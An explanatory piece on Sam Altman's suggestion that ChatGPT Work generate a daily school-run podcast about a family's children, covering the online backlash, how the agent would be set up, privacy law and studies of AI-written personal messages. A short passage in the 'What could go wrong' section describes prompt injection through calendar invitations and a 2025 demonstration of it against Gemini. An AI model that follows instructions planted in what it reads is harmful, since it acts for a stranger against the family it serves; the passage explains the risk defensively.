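# Sam Altman's suggestion of ChatGPT podcasts for children and the criticism it drew

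## What Altman posted and how people replied

On Friday 31 July 2026 Sam Altman, co-founder and chief executive of the artificial intelligence (AI) company OpenAI, suggested on the social network X that parents could have ChatGPT make a podcast about their children every morning for the drive to school. His post was about ChatGPT Work, a product related to OpenAI's ChatGPT chatbot. ChatGPT Work is an agent, which means an AI system that uses other software to carry out a task in several steps instead of only answering a question. AI would generate both the script and the voices of the podcast, which would be about one family and made only for that family.

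The suggestion was poorly received. The most popular reply, from the animator Alex Hirsch, was "What if you just talked to your children?", and within a day it had more than ten times as many likes as Altman's post. Journalists in countries including Pakistan and Romania reported on the exchange over the following week, and a columnist was still arguing against the suggestion at the end of August. Many of the people who wrote about it saw playing some audio in a car as a test of how far AI should enter family life.

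### The post

Altman's post was three short paragraphs in lower case, which Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman consiglia l'AI invece di parlare con i figli* reproduces in full. He called the idea a "cool use case of chatgpt work i heard last night" and then explained how it works. A parent connects the family's calendars to ChatGPT and explains what the children are interested in. ChatGPT then makes a new podcast episode every morning, which Altman suggested could include "one kid's soccer game that afternoon, one kid's upcoming birthday, some news, etc."

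So most of the parent's work comes at the start, and the agent does the daily part. The agent would get the game and the birthday from the calendar. Few families record a child's interests there, so somebody has to tell ChatGPT about them, and again when they change. The news comes from outside the household.

Several later accounts dropped the words "i heard last night", which show that Altman was passing on an idea from a person he did not name. He did not claim to have tried it, and his own son was too young for a school run. Ngo (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says his kids will 'never be smarter than AI'* that Altman announced the boy's birth on X on 22 February 2025, about seventeen months before the post. The family in the example has at least two children, one of them old enough to have a soccer game. Readers could still understandably have taken the post as a father's own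 tip, because Fortune (2025) had reported a year earlier that Altman used ChatGPT "constantly" as a new parent.

Altman also did not say whether the podcast should replace conversation in the car or start one, how long an episode would be, or whether the parent driving would listen too or pause it to ask questions. His post fits both a programme that fills the whole drive and a three-minute bulletin that the family then talks over, but most of the people who replied pictured the longer programme.

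### The replies

Hirsch created the Disney animated series *Gravity Falls*. Venable (2026) interviewed him in September for *Gravity Falls Creator Hyped Incredible New Book*, about a new book on the show. He has no particular standing in debates about AI or child development, and his reply was a single eight-word question with no argument. The "you" in it could refer to Altman or to any parent tempted by the idea.

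Hirsch replied about three hours after Altman's post, and the actor Mike Dargatis followed some twenty minutes later. These times come from the number that identifies each post, which X builds partly from the time of posting. The numbers for Altman's post and three of the replies appear in the links in InternetUA's *Замість розмови з дітьми — ШІ-подкаст* (2026), a Ukrainian article that credits the technology site Futurism. Dargatis remarked on how strange it was that people in the technology business had drifted so far from normal human behaviour, and did not discuss the podcast itself.

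The stand-up comedian Gianmarco Soresi commented about 33 hours after Altman's post, when the exchange was already news. Soresi wrote that he could not stop thinking about it. He found the idea repulsive, but he was more preoccupied with Altman, who was trying to persuade Americans of the benefits of AI and, in Soresi's view, was so unaware of what the public cares about that he had expected them to find this attractive.

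A fourth reply circulated widely without its author's name. *Sam Altman says a ‘cool use case’ for ChatGPT* (Van Leuven, 2026), an article from the newsletter publisher Morning Brew that Fortune republished, quoted a user who called replacing "real human connection" with AI "the worst possible use case for it". Van Leuven counted this among the milder criticisms. It comes closest of the replies to stating a principle, and it uses Altman's own phrase, "use case", to criticize his idea.

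Others were ruder or funnier. One user, whose reply Punto Informatico translated into Italian, felt sorry for Altman because he probably thought this was a *good* use and had no idea how unsettling it sounded, and asked for normal people to run technology companies. Another begged that nobody let Altman have children. Punto Informatico called that reply out of place and too late, since Altman had been a father since 2025. The actor and filmmaker Justine Bateman also objected, saying that generated podcasts would replace real conversations on the school drive. Brett T. (2026) mentioned her criticism in the headline *Cool Use for ChatGPT Is Not Cool at All; Justine Bateman Scolds*.

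These people had different complaints, though the coverage tended to group them together. Hirsch, Bateman and the unnamed user objected to what would happen in the car, while Dargatis objected to the sort of person who would think of the idea. Soresi criticized the salesmanship, because an executive who needs the public's trust had misjudged what the public would find appealing. That criticism would hold even if the podcast turned out to be harmless, or good for children.

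### The like counts

The earliest figures date from Saturday morning, 1 August, less than a day after the post. *Sam Altman faces backlash over ChatGPT podcast idea for children* (Shah, 2026) reported about 9,600 likes for Altman and 122,000 for Hirsch, about 13 times as many. By 8 August, Hirsch had about 18 times as many, with about 202,000 likes to Altman's 11,000, according to *奥特曼的ChatGPT育儿大法，捅了马蜂窝* ("Altman's ChatGPT parenting method has stirred up a hornets' nest"), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026).

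Nearly all of the change came from Hirsch's reply, which gained about 80,000 likes over the week, a two-thirds increase from the first morning. Altman's post gained about 1,400. People seem to have kept finding the reply through reposts and news stories long after they stopped finding, or at least liking, the post. Much of the disagreement between articles that report only the ratio of likes also comes from their different dates. 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼提出用AI打造亲子晨间播客，遭网友批评* (2026), published on 2 August, puts Hirsch's likes at roughly ten times Altman's, and InternetUA, two days later, puts them at almost twenty times.

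The repost counts are less useful. Shah reported around 300 for Altman's post on the first Saturday, and 凤凰网 reported 3,900 on 8 August. A thirteenfold rise is hard to believe in a week when the same post's likes grew by about 15 per cent. Most likely, the two figures measure different things. X lets users repost a post as it stands or quote it with a comment, and a total that includes quotes will be far higher for a post that thousands of people wanted to mock. Neither article explains its figure, so this is a guess, and the repost counts are not a sound basis for comparison.

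People on X say a post has been ratioed when a critical reply gets far more likes than the post itself. Altman's post is a very clear case by that standard. Yet Van Leuven wrote that Altman "didn't exactly get ratioed", while adding in the same sentence that several snarky replies had far more likes than the post. She may have meant an older sense of the word, in which a post is ratioed when its replies outnumber its likes. Altman's post probably wasn't ratioed in that sense. Tsiao (2026) wrote in *Should AI Be Making a Podcast for Your Kid’s Commute?* of thousands of responses along Hirsch's lines, but the post had around ten thousand likes.

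The post's ten thousand likes are most of the evidence that anyone on X supported the suggestion. IBTimes UK's *'What If You Just Talked to Your Children?'* (2026) says the suggestion divided opinion, and 星島日報's *美國OpenAI CEO阿爾特曼建議用AI製作家庭播客，引發網民嘲諷與爭議* (2026), a report in a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, has a subheading about polarised reactions. InternetUA reported that the idea had found no support among users, which is an overstatement given the likes. Fortune, Punto Informatico, InternetUA and Phoenix quoted only hostile replies, though there may have been supportive ones that they left out.

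The totals show that Hirsch's reply was far more popular than Altman's suggestion among people who saw both on X that week, but they don't show what parents in general think. Liking a good one-line joke takes a moment and doesn't commit anyone to a view about children and AI. Hirsch also has his own admirers, who would have seen the reply because he wrote it. Parents who liked Altman's idea had little reason to say so among people who were mocking it.

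### How the story spread

The exchange was in the news by Saturday 1 August, when Brett T. wrote about it for Twitchy, an American site that builds its stories out of posts on X. Shah's report for the Pakistani broadcaster ARY News and the first of the Phoenix articles followed on Sunday. Van Leuven's piece, the report in 星島日報 and, in France, 24matins' *Sam Altman relance le débat sur ChatGPT et le rôle des parents* (2026) appeared on Monday. On Tuesday the story reached Italy, Ukraine and Romania. Jucan's Romanian article, *Șeful OpenAI e criticat după o sugestie făcută familiilor cu copii* (2026), took a headline from a remark very like Dargatis's, about how cut off from reality these people are.

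The coverage was widespread, but there was less reporting behind it than the number of outlets suggests. 星島日報 relayed a story from Fortune, which had republished it from Morning Brew. InternetUA took its text from another Ukrainian site, which had taken it from Futurism. Shah and 24matins gave identical Saturday-morning counts and then made the same points in the same order, including a comparison with Microsoft's chief executive, so they must have shared a source. That source was probably the technology site TechCrunch. Both mentioned an OpenAI job advertisement for a product manager for families, which Phoenix later credited to TechCrunch.

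Some accounts changed details of Altman's post. Shah presented the podcast as a new feature of ChatGPT Work, though Altman had only described a use for the existing product. The Phoenix article of 2 August reversed the second step by having ChatGPT summarise the children's interests for the parent, whereas Altman had the parent explaining them to ChatGPT. The change makes the parent sound like someone who does not know what the children like. Punto Informatico went further, claiming in its headline that Altman recommended AI *instead of* talking to one's children, and in its opening that the podcast was meant to keep them quiet on the way to school. Altman had written neither. Both claims are interpretations close to Hirsch's, which by then had been seen and liked far more often than Altman's post.

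Later writers said more about what the exchange meant. Van Leuven had already discussed the post alongside the growing business of AI tools for running a household. On 5 August, Dave Pell, in NextDraft's *Altman'd States*, declined to judge anyone's parenting, since his own son was born around the same time as the iPhone. He took the exchange as a sign of how bad many AI executives are at marketing their products. The Phoenix article of 8 August raised the issue of the privacy of the family's data. Tsiao's column appeared on 27 August on Plugged In, a media guide for parents from the Christian organisation Focus on the Family. In a brief post, the Brazilian technology blog Manual do Usuário printed Altman's text, sarcastically listed it among the great ideas of the "AI bros", and gave Hirsch's question as the only argument against it.

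Neither Altman nor OpenAI is known to have answered the criticism. Phoenix's long article of 8 August covers the counts, Altman's earlier remarks about fatherhood and the company's plans for families, but mentions no response. Altman seems to have left the post up, since its likes could still be counted that day. The closest thing to a comment from inside the company came on the Saturday, when its president, Greg Brockman, wrote on X that people want AI to save them time or improve their time with others, and do not want it standing between them. The Phoenix article of 2 August described this as partial agreement with Altman's critics. However, Brockman was writing about how OpenAI's staff feel when ChatGPT asks them to do things, and the text Phoenix quoted mentions neither the podcast nor Altman.

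## How ChatGPT would make the podcast and what it must know about the children

Making the podcast takes about eight steps, though Altman's post made it sound like a single request. OpenAI's documentation covers nearly all of them, but not the step that turns the written script into audio. A family would probably need a second tool for that.

### What ChatGPT Work can do

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026, three weeks before the post. The examples in its announcement, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), are sales leads, month-end accounts and marketing briefs, and none involves a family. Web and phone access went first to subscribers to Pro, the most expensive plan for individuals, and was due to reach the cheaper Plus plan within days. People on the free plan could use it only in the desktop app. OpenAI's current product page, *ChatGPT Work*, lists much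 the same access, so a parent would have to pay for at least Plus to run the podcast from a phone.

The product included scheduling from the start. One example in the announcement is a task that checks websites every morning, summarises what has changed and sends a report. If the agent read a calendar and the news instead, the report could be the podcast's script.

Audio is harder, since OpenAI lists documents, spreadsheets, slides, reports and websites among the things ChatGPT Work makes, but not recordings. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), which cover late June to the end of October, list no feature for making podcasts or audio files, though they list many other audio features, including live voice conversations and transcripts of uploaded recordings. OpenAI had already given this ability to "workspace agents", which can create audio files as part of their responses, according to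 its *ChatGPT Business release notes* (2026). But workspace agents are for companies, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, and an ordinary family account does not include them.

Altman's unnamed source may still have gotten the podcast to work. ChatGPT Work shares its technology with Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers, and someone comfortable with code could get such an agent to call a separate speech service, though that requires much more of the user than asking for a podcast.

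### One Tuesday, step by step

In an invented example, Nora is nine and has a soccer game at 4 pm on Tuesday. Her brother Ben is six and has a birthday on Saturday. Their father sets up the podcast on Sunday evening.

Altman begins with a connector, a link that lets ChatGPT read another service once the user approves it. OpenAI now packages connectors as "plugins", which users install from a page in the settings, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT*. Altman wrote of family calendars in the plural, but Notebookcheck reported that ChatGPT accepted only one Google account per plugin until 28 August, so in July two parents with separate accounts could not have connected both. OpenAI added the connection to Apple's iCloud Calendar on 27 October.

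A shared calendar inside one Google account may not work either. In *Google Calendar connector only searches the primary calendar, not secondary calendars*, a user of OpenAI's forum described creating an event in a calendar called "Home". ChatGPT could not find the event until the user moved it to the main calendar. Pollock had similar trouble with a separate planning calendar. Many families would put a child's soccer game in a separate calendar, but two reports are too few to show how common the fault is, and OpenAI may have since fixed it.

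Next, the father explains that Nora likes volcanoes and goalkeeping and that Ben likes sharks. His best option is to put this in the task's instructions rather than in a file in a ChatGPT project, which is a folder for related chats and files. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* warns that a task created in a project cannot open the files stored there.

OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* recommends running a task once in an ordinary chat and correcting the result before scheduling it. The father tries the task, asks for a shorter episode, and schedules it for 6.30 on school mornings. He also needs a paid plan to set an exact time. Free accounts can have a daily task, but only in a loose window such as "morning", so the episode could arrive at nine, after the family has left at 7.50.

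The task starts at 6.30 on Tuesday. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, work begun on the web or a phone runs on OpenAI's computers, so the father's laptop can be off. The agent reads the calendar and finds the time and field for Nora's game. It finds Ben's birthday, which is on Saturday, only if the instructions ask for the week ahead. It then adds the children's interests, searches the web for a suitable item about volcanoes or sharks, and writes the script.

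A three-minute script is about 450 words. The father could turn it into speech with the service described in OpenAI's *Text to speech*, which takes a text and a choice of voice and returns a recording. OpenAI's *Create speech* limits each request to 4,096 characters, enough for three minutes. A ten-minute episode would need three requests and some way of joining the recordings. Codex can do this work with a ready-made set of instructions, but according to Playbooks' *speech*, these require an API key, the password that programmers use to reach OpenAI's models. OpenAI is shutting down the speech models behind this service on 6 January 2027, so a father who had built his podcast on them in August would soon have to rebuild it.

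The recording still has to reach the car. A scheduled task can notify the father by email or on his phone, which gets him the text. For audio, an agent can use Spotify's free Save to Spotify tool to put a private "Personal Podcast" in the user's library. Spotify announced the tool on 7 May, two months before ChatGPT Work existed, and names Codex among the agents that can use it. PPC Land's *How to save AI generated audio to Spotify with a CLI tool* points out that the tool only transfers a finished audio file and does not create one. The user also has to install it on a desktop computer by typing commands.

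The father could more easily ask ChatGPT to read the morning's script aloud before he pulls out of the drive. Its voice feature has worked inside ChatGPT Work on phones since 23 September. He would have to start it by hand every day, because scheduled tasks do not support voice chats.

Spotify has already built something much closer to what Altman described, including the hard part. Spotify's *Meet Studio* describes an app that makes a short podcast every morning from the user's calendar, inbox and a few news stories, and saves it to Spotify without a second tool. The app is an early version, open only to some paying adult subscribers with Apple computers, and the computer has to be on when the episode is due.

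### What could go wrong

Suppose the coach cancels Nora's game on Monday night in the parents' group chat and nobody updates the calendar. At 6.30 the agent still finds a game at 4 pm and writes a cheerful preview of it. This is a small but annoying failure, since the father knows the game is off and can say so. Since 25 August, tasks in ChatGPT Work have been able to start when a Gmail message arrives, so an emailed cancellation from the club could prompt a correction, but a calendar change cannot start a task.

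An invented detail could do more harm. Two calendar entries provide little material for a 450-word script, and language models tend to fill such gaps with plausible inventions. The script might mention a save that Nora never made, or say that one of Ben's friends will be at a party the friend wasn't invited to. OpenAI's *Plugins and skills* includes a sample instruction, written for business meetings, that tells ChatGPT to flag missing details "instead of guessing". The father could use the same instruction, which would make the podcast more accurate but probably duller, since there is little to say about a mostly blank week.

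The news is the part the father can least predict. Ben likes sharks, and the most prominent shark story on any morning may well be about an attack. Volcano stories often include deaths. Nora, at nine, might cope with either, but both children hear the same recording, so it has to suit the younger one. The father can ask for only good news or name a children's news site for the agent to use, which should remove most of the problem. To be sure the news is suitable, he has to read the script before they leave. That takes only three minutes, but he has to do it every day, and the scheme was supposed to need work only at the start.

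Somebody outside the family could also tamper with the script. Depending on the owner's settings, a stranger's invitation can appear in a calendar before the owner accepts it, and an agent that reads the calendar will read the invitation. If the invitation contains an instruction, the agent may follow it as though the father had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In 2025 Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair demonstrated it by using calendar invitations to make Google's Gemini assistant operate lights and window shutters in a home.

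OpenAI's approval system offers some protection, because ChatGPT may need the user's permission before it sends a message or changes data in another service. This should make it harder for a stranger to have the family's details sent elsewhere. It won't keep an offensive sentence out of the script, because the father asked for the script to be written. A prank on one family seems unlikely, but two children in the back seat would hear it from a voice they have learned to trust.

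Some mornings there may be no episode, because OpenAI pauses tasks that are waiting for approval and may pause inactive ones. Uploading to Spotify might also need approval, in which case the father would wake up to a request that he has to approve before the episode is uploaded.

### What ChatGPT would hold about the children

The podcast works only if ChatGPT knows quite a lot about each child. For Nora and Ben, that would include at least the following:

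| Detail | Where ChatGPT gets it | In the invented family |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Calendar entries and the father's instructions | Nora and Ben |
| Age | The instructions, or a birthday entry | Nine, and seven on Saturday |
| School hours | The timing of the task and the term dates | In the car at 7.50 on school days |
| Places | The location given in a calendar entry | The soccer field, on Tuesday at 4 pm |
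| Friends | Play dates and party plans | The guests at Ben's birthday |
| Interests | The father's instructions | Volcanoes, goalkeeping and sharks |

No single line of this is very sensitive, but a stranger who read all of it would know where a nine-year-old called Nora will be at four o'clock and what to talk to her about. The calendar probably also includes things the podcast doesn't need, such as a doctor's appointment or the other parent's travel dates.

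How long OpenAI keeps this information depends mostly on the father. OpenAI's general rule has been to keep a chat until the user deletes it and then remove it from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. According to OpenAI, connecting a Google calendar does not by itself create a stored copy of the whole calendar, because ChatGPT fetches what it needs for each request. But what it fetches for the podcast ends up in the script, and the scripts accumulate. An American school year has about 180 days, so by the summer the father's account would contain something like a daily record of his children's year. He can't easily delete the scripts along the way, because deleting a task's chat also pauses the task. Deleting the task leaves the chat in place.

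OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* says the company does not train its general models on data taken directly from connected Google apps, or use that data for advertising. It makes exceptions for conversations that a user submits as feedback, material that a user pastes in, and data "included in ChatGPT's response". A podcast script is a response, so the last exception, read literally, covers the game and the birthday, the two facts that Altman's example was built around. The rule never protected the children's interests, because the father typed them in himself.

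The father can switch most of this off. According to OpenAI, the "Improve the model for everyone" setting controls whether eligible conversations on personal plans are used for training. Kaspersky's *Privacy settings in ChatGPT* confirms that turning it off keeps a user's prompts and uploads out of training. He would also need to avoid the thumbs-up button, since OpenAI treats a rated conversation as feedback. He can turn off Memory, which carries information from one chat into others, and disconnect Google at any time.

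The children's details could also leak in two less obvious ways. When ChatGPT searches the web, it may use details from the conversation, so a search for local soccer news could include the name of Nora's team. And if the father shares his task with another parent, anyone who opens the link can read the full instructions, including the children's names and interests. For this reason, OpenAI warns users to keep sensitive personal information out of the instructions.

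### What the law says when a parent supplies the data

The main American law on children's online privacy is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). It requires an online service that is directed at children under 13, or whose operator knows a user is under 13, to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information *from* the child. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces COPPA, says in its guidance that the law does not cover information about children that parents provide. In the invented family, all the information comes from the father, so he can give OpenAI the details of Nora's whole week without COPPA applying. Because the law relies on parents to guard their children's data, it offers little protection when a parent shares that data.

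The legal position could change if the children talked to ChatGPT instead of only listening to a recording. If Ben asked ChatGPT's voice feature how big the shark was, the recording of his voice would be personal information from a six-year-old. But ChatGPT is a service for a general audience, so COPPA would apply only if OpenAI actually knew that a child under 13 was speaking. Even where COPPA doesn't apply, the Commission can use its general power against deceptive practices if OpenAI breaks its privacy promises.

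Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Nora and Ben have rights over information about them, whoever supplied it. Their father is exempt because the regulation does not cover purely personal or household activities. Companies that provide the means for those activities are not exempt, so OpenAI needs a legal basis for processing the children's data. If it relies on its own legitimate interests, it must weigh them against the children's, and the regulation requires particular care with children. Data about health and religion has stricter protection, which could apply if the calendar includes a therapist or Sunday school. The age limits for consent, between 13 and 16 depending on the country, apply to services offered directly to a child, so they do not settle whether OpenAI may process this data.

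### Is this worse than an online calendar?

凤凰网 raised the privacy objection early, in an article of 8 August that asked how long a company would keep such information, whether everyone in the family had agreed to the upload, and whether children could later delete the records their parents had left. In Europe a grown-up Nora could ask OpenAI to erase data about her, though she would have to show that one of the regulation's grounds applied, and OpenAI would have to find the data in her father's account. In the United States COPPA would give her no such right. Futurism's *Parents Using ChatGPT to Rear Their Children* reports that experts advise parents not to enter any sensitive information about their children into ChatGPT, partly because hackers might obtain it.

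A defender of the podcast could reply that most of this information is online already, and for the soccer game and the birthday that seems right. Google has had the game since the father typed it in, and the club and the school probably keep their own records on other companies' computers. A family that accepted all that without a second thought can't easily object strongly to the podcast. OpenAI becomes one more company with these two facts, as does Spotify if the father uses it.

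The reply is weaker for the rest of what the podcast needs. A calendar doesn't show that Ben loves sharks or contain a few paragraphs about him each day. Somebody has to write a description of each child, keep it up to date and give it to a company that may use it for training unless a parent finds the setting that prevents this. The family calendar also includes other people, such as the party guests, whose parents haven't agreed to this. Stegall (2026), in *Get started with ChatGPT Work*, tells users not to connect a company calendar to a personal account without the company's permission, but a parent's late meeting may determine who drives Nora to the game.

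A parent could considerably reduce the privacy risk by first opting out of having their chats used for training, then using nicknames and leaving out the names of the school and the field. The podcast would be almost as good without these details, since Nora already knows where she plays.

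## Why critics say parents should do the talking themselves

Fixing every privacy setting would not answer Hirsch's question of why parents don't just talk to their children. Columnists expanded on that question for much of August, and they tended to run three arguments together. First, they argued that a recording takes up time in which a parent and child could talk. Second, remembering a child's game is a way of caring about the child, and a parent who leaves it to software gives that up. Third, the agent, instead of the family, picks what is worth mentioning about the child's day. A defence of the podcast that answers one of these arguments may not answer another.

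These critics objected to the programme playing in the car, but few of them wanted AI out of family life altogether. Robert Shrimsley (2026) wrote in the Financial Times article *Can AI improve my parenting?* that the technology has useful things to offer parents, though he did not count Altman's tips among them. Tsiao was content to let ChatGPT suggest a quick dinner recipe. The technology outlet QbitAI, which wrote the long 凤凰网 article of 8 August, thought that an AI that organised the family's schedule would be a real help to busy parents.

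### The drive as time together

A school run puts a parent and child together at the same time every weekday with little to do besides the driving, so they can talk without having to set aside time for it. For a parent who works long hours, this may be a good part of their conversation with the child that day. QbitAI pointed out that Altman himself had told an interviewer that having no time to spend with his child was what pained him most.

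The playwright Matthew Gasda wrote in UnHerd (2026) that parents and children could talk instead of listening to a podcast about themselves. Tsiao wrote that talking to one's children on the commute should not feel like a "menial task". (The column may not be Tsiao's, since it ends with a biography of another contributor, Jonah Parker.) QbitAI gave the best reason to object: people in a family get to know each other through the silences in which somebody hunts for a topic and the chat that wanders away from it, even if both look inefficient. Conversation can change subject in a way that a scripted programme can't, so a father who asks Nora about goalkeeping may end up hearing about the girl she no longer sits with at lunch.

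A design consultant and father of three argues in his Chinese-language newsletter, privacyux (2026), that playing a podcast in the car stops a child from getting the parent's attention. A child in the back seat sees the back of the parent's head and has to compete with the traffic, so the child calls out repeatedly until the parent answers. The consultant cites a 2012 study by Noy, who analysed video of five Jerusalem families driving to school, and a 2021 study by Eilittä, Haddington and Vatanen of how children compete for a driver's attention.

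This is a stronger argument than the columnists', because the child loses out without having asked for the podcast. But the evidence doesn't fully support it. Five families is a very small sample, and neither study, as the consultant describes them, looked at what happens while a recording is playing. Six-year-olds can talk during one. The consultant's account is also second-hand, and an AI agent helped with the research and first draft, though he says he checked every source against the original.

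Tsiao made a more practical complaint, that the podcast saves no time, because a parent who can describe the children's interests and keeps their calendar has already done the work. Gasda wrote in UnHerd that the time phones save is mostly spent on phones. The father drives for twenty minutes with or without a podcast, so it can spare him only the effort of talking. An agent that sorts out the week's calendar, however, could free half an hour on Sunday evening for him to spend with the children. QbitAI similarly argued that a good family assistant should give parents more time with their children rather than keep the children company itself.

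But Altman called the idea cool and never promised it would save anyone time. If he meant the podcast as fun for the children, the complaint that it saves no time is irrelevant, as it would be for a board game.

Parents already play the radio, music and audiobooks in the car, and few people tell them to switch off and talk. Anyone who objects to the podcast because it fills the drive must also object to audiobooks or explain the difference. One possible difference is the subject. An audiobook gives a family something new to talk about rather than the day's own news, whereas a podcast about Nora's game and Ben's birthday covers what a parent would bring up first. "Big game today" sounds feeble after a cheerful voice has previewed the game for a minute. But the preview might instead get Nora talking about the game all the way to school. Only measurement can settle which happens more often,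 and the columnists offered none.

Even an unhelpful three-minute episode would leave seventeen minutes of a twenty-minute drive free, and in a family that has the radio on every morning, it would mostly replace the radio. Its mistakes might even start a conversation. privacyux describes a 2019 study in which Beneteau and colleagues put Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, in ten families' homes for four weeks. When Alexa misinterpreted a request, family members helped one another rephrase it. The consultant rightly notes that families cannot repair a recording this way because it takes no input, but children can still correct it. If the podcast previews a game that the coach cancelled last night, Nora will probably point out the mistake.

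On some mornings, parents and children wouldn't talk much anyway. In Schoolbag's *AI yah! Is AI Replacing Me as a Parent?*, a parent describes watching their son laugh with an AI and feeling left out, even jealous. The parent then reflected that they had already had a great day and were both too tired to be very good company, and decided that letting the AI keep him laughing probably wasn't so terrible.

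### Remembering as a way of caring

At 7.50 on Tuesday, Nora already knows that she has a game at four. When her father mentions it, he shows her that he remembered and that he was thinking about her game while he looked for the car keys. An agent can produce the same sentence from the calendar without anyone having thought about her game. A more accurate script or a more natural voice would not help, because the reminder is valuable for the thought behind it rather than its words.

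The Spectator Australia's *AI psychosis* (2026) said sarcastically that nothing bonds a family like "a robot voice reading out your children's lives to them". It also quoted an X user who called the idea a way to "outsource knowing your own kids". QbitAI accepted that AI can remind a parent of the match, look up the rules and suggest a few topics, but said it cannot replace a parent who asks whether the child enjoyed playing and listens properly to the answer. O'Reilly's November column in the Irish Times, *In the sad world of AI parenting* (2026), likewise called being present "priceless", whether a parent is reading a story or helping to build a fantasy football team.

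Before Altman's post, the journalist Amanda Hess had made a related point about parents who ask chatbots for advice. Fast Company Middle East's *The AI baby boom is here* quotes an email in which she wrote that something is lost when parents turn to chatbots too quickly, because asking friends, neighbours and relatives for help builds bonds that support children as they grow up. Hess was worried about ties outside the household, so her point does not apply directly to a recording in the car. But her reasoning does carry over, since asking a question can do good apart from the answer it gets, and a parent who already knows the answer may still have a reason to ask.

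Brockman's post about OpenAI's staff, which Willison (2026) reproduces, describes people who dislike getting a request from a colleague's ChatGPT. They would happily do the same work if the colleague took the trouble to ask them personally.

A parent who plays the podcast still has plenty of chances to talk to the child. Nora's father can play it in the morning and still ask her in the afternoon whether she had fun, which is the question in QbitAI's example. He can also pause the recording when it mentions the game and ask if she is nervous. If he is forgetful, he may ask only because the podcast reminded him. The critics assume that a father who relies on software for reminders will also stop asking. Some fathers might, but none of the critics showed that this happens.

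privacyux proposes a simple test. A parent turns the podcast off for one drive and tries to talk about the afternoon's game and the coming birthday from memory. The consultant thinks a parent who can't do it is probably overloaded with information, and that AI should help with the overload and leave the conversation alone.

### Experiments on messages written with AI

Researchers have not tested generated podcasts about children, but they have studied how people react when someone uses AI to write a personal message, which is close to the argument about effort. Bingjie Liu of Ohio State University and two co-authors ran an early online experiment with 208 adults, according to ScienceBlog's *AI can help write a message to a friend*. Participants thought that a fictional friend who had sent them a message had put in less effort if AI had helped with it. Ohio State University's *AI can help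 write a message to a friend* (2023) adds that the effect went beyond the message itself.

The experiment also included a friend who got help from another person. A 2023 study by Ohio State University's Liu, published in the *Journal of Social and Personal Relationships*, found no significant difference between human and AI help in how participants rated the friend's effort, their satisfaction with the friendship, their uncertainty about it or the appropriateness of the help. With 208 participants, the study could easily have missed a small difference, but the result suggests that people object more to the delegating than to the use of AI. Nora's father would face the same objection if he paid a student to write the script.

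The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises six studies by Scott Claessens and colleagues, with nearly 4,000 participants in the UK. Participants tended to think worse of people who had used AI, even for computer code and daily schedules, and the effect was strongest for love letters, apologies and wedding vows. According to Digital Watch's *Study warns against using AI for Valentine’s messages*, people who used AI for personal messages came across as lazier and as less caring, authentic and trustworthy, even when the writing was good and the sender had been open about using AI.

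A family podcast is hard to place on that range. A commentary from the University of Guelph lists planning a daily schedule among the tasks for which people tolerate AI, and much of the podcast is a schedule read aloud. A few warm words about Ben turning seven are closer to a birthday card. Altman mentioned the birthday and the soccer game in the same sentence, but people would probably judge a father more harshly for leaving the birthday to AI.

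*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) tests two explanations for why AI lowers people's opinion of a sender. Using AI may make the sender look cold, or it may make the message weaker evidence of what the sender is like. The researchers used both friendly and unfriendly messages to separate the two explanations, because if AI makes people look cold, it should do so whatever the message says.

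In the first of their two studies, 119 adults imagined planning a neighbourhood event with a friend called John. The event went badly, and John sent a message that either apologised or blamed them for it. ChatGPT had in fact written every version. Half of the participants saw a label saying that parts of the message "were written with the help of AI", and the other half saw no label. Participants then rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John did, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers combined the two ratings:

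score for warmth = warm rating ÷ (warm rating + cold rating)

A score of 0.5 means the message gives no evidence of whether John is warm or cold, and a score further from 0.5 in either direction means stronger evidence. The AI label made apologies weaker evidence of warmth and blame weaker evidence of coldness. The second study added thanks and boasts and brought the total to 399 people. Participants rated senders as less warm when AI had helped with thanks or an apology, but not when it had helped with boasts or blame. So AI help made the messages weaker evidence of the sender's warmth or coldness, and did not make the sender look cold.

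The same formula makes the argument about care more exact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate a warm father 8 and a cold father 2 for how likely he is to ask about the game at breakfast. The score is 8 ÷ (8 + 2), or 0.8. A scheduled podcast mentions the game every time, whatever the father is thinking about that morning, so the ratings might be 6 and 5, which gives 6 ÷ (6 + 5), or about 0.55. Nora would learn very little from the podcast about whether her father cares, but she would have no reason to think he doesn't. This is a much milder criticism than the one most people on X were making.

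The father did set it all up, though, and he probably wouldn't have spent Sunday evening explaining volcanoes and goalkeeping to an agent if he didn't care about his children. *From Content to Strategy* (2026), an interview study of people who had all used AI for advice on communicating with others, found that most saw another person's use of it as a sign of real effort, and only a few thought it insincere. One participant, Kelly, discovered that her mother was asking AI how to talk to her, and said it felt so warm that she almost wanted to cry.

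Kelly's story is the defenders' best evidence here because it involves a real parent. But her mother asked the AI for advice and then did the talking herself, which is what the critics recommend. The interviewees also all used AI already, so they were likely to be sympathetic. Probably only the credit for the initial effort carries over to the podcast. The children may be touched that their father made them a show, but much less touched by later episodes.

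The children wouldn't see some of the effort anyway. Ohio State University's *Researcher Spotlight*, on Liu's later work, reports that people often put more effort into refining a message written with AI than into writing one alone. The father who reads each script to check for shark attacks does something similar before the children are in the car, and they won't know unless he tells them.

All of this research concerns how adults judge other adults, mostly in imagined situations, so it is a better guide to the reaction on X than to how children in the back seat would react. Much like Claessens's participants, the people who mocked Altman were judging a stranger who would use AI for something personal. Parents may judge themselves in the same way. PsyPost's *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine’s Day could be disastrous* describes five experiments in which people felt guiltier when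 they imagined using AI to write birthday cards, love letters and other messages to people they loved than when they imagined writing the messages themselves. The guilt came partly from passing off the words as their own, which a father playing an obviously artificial voice would not be doing.

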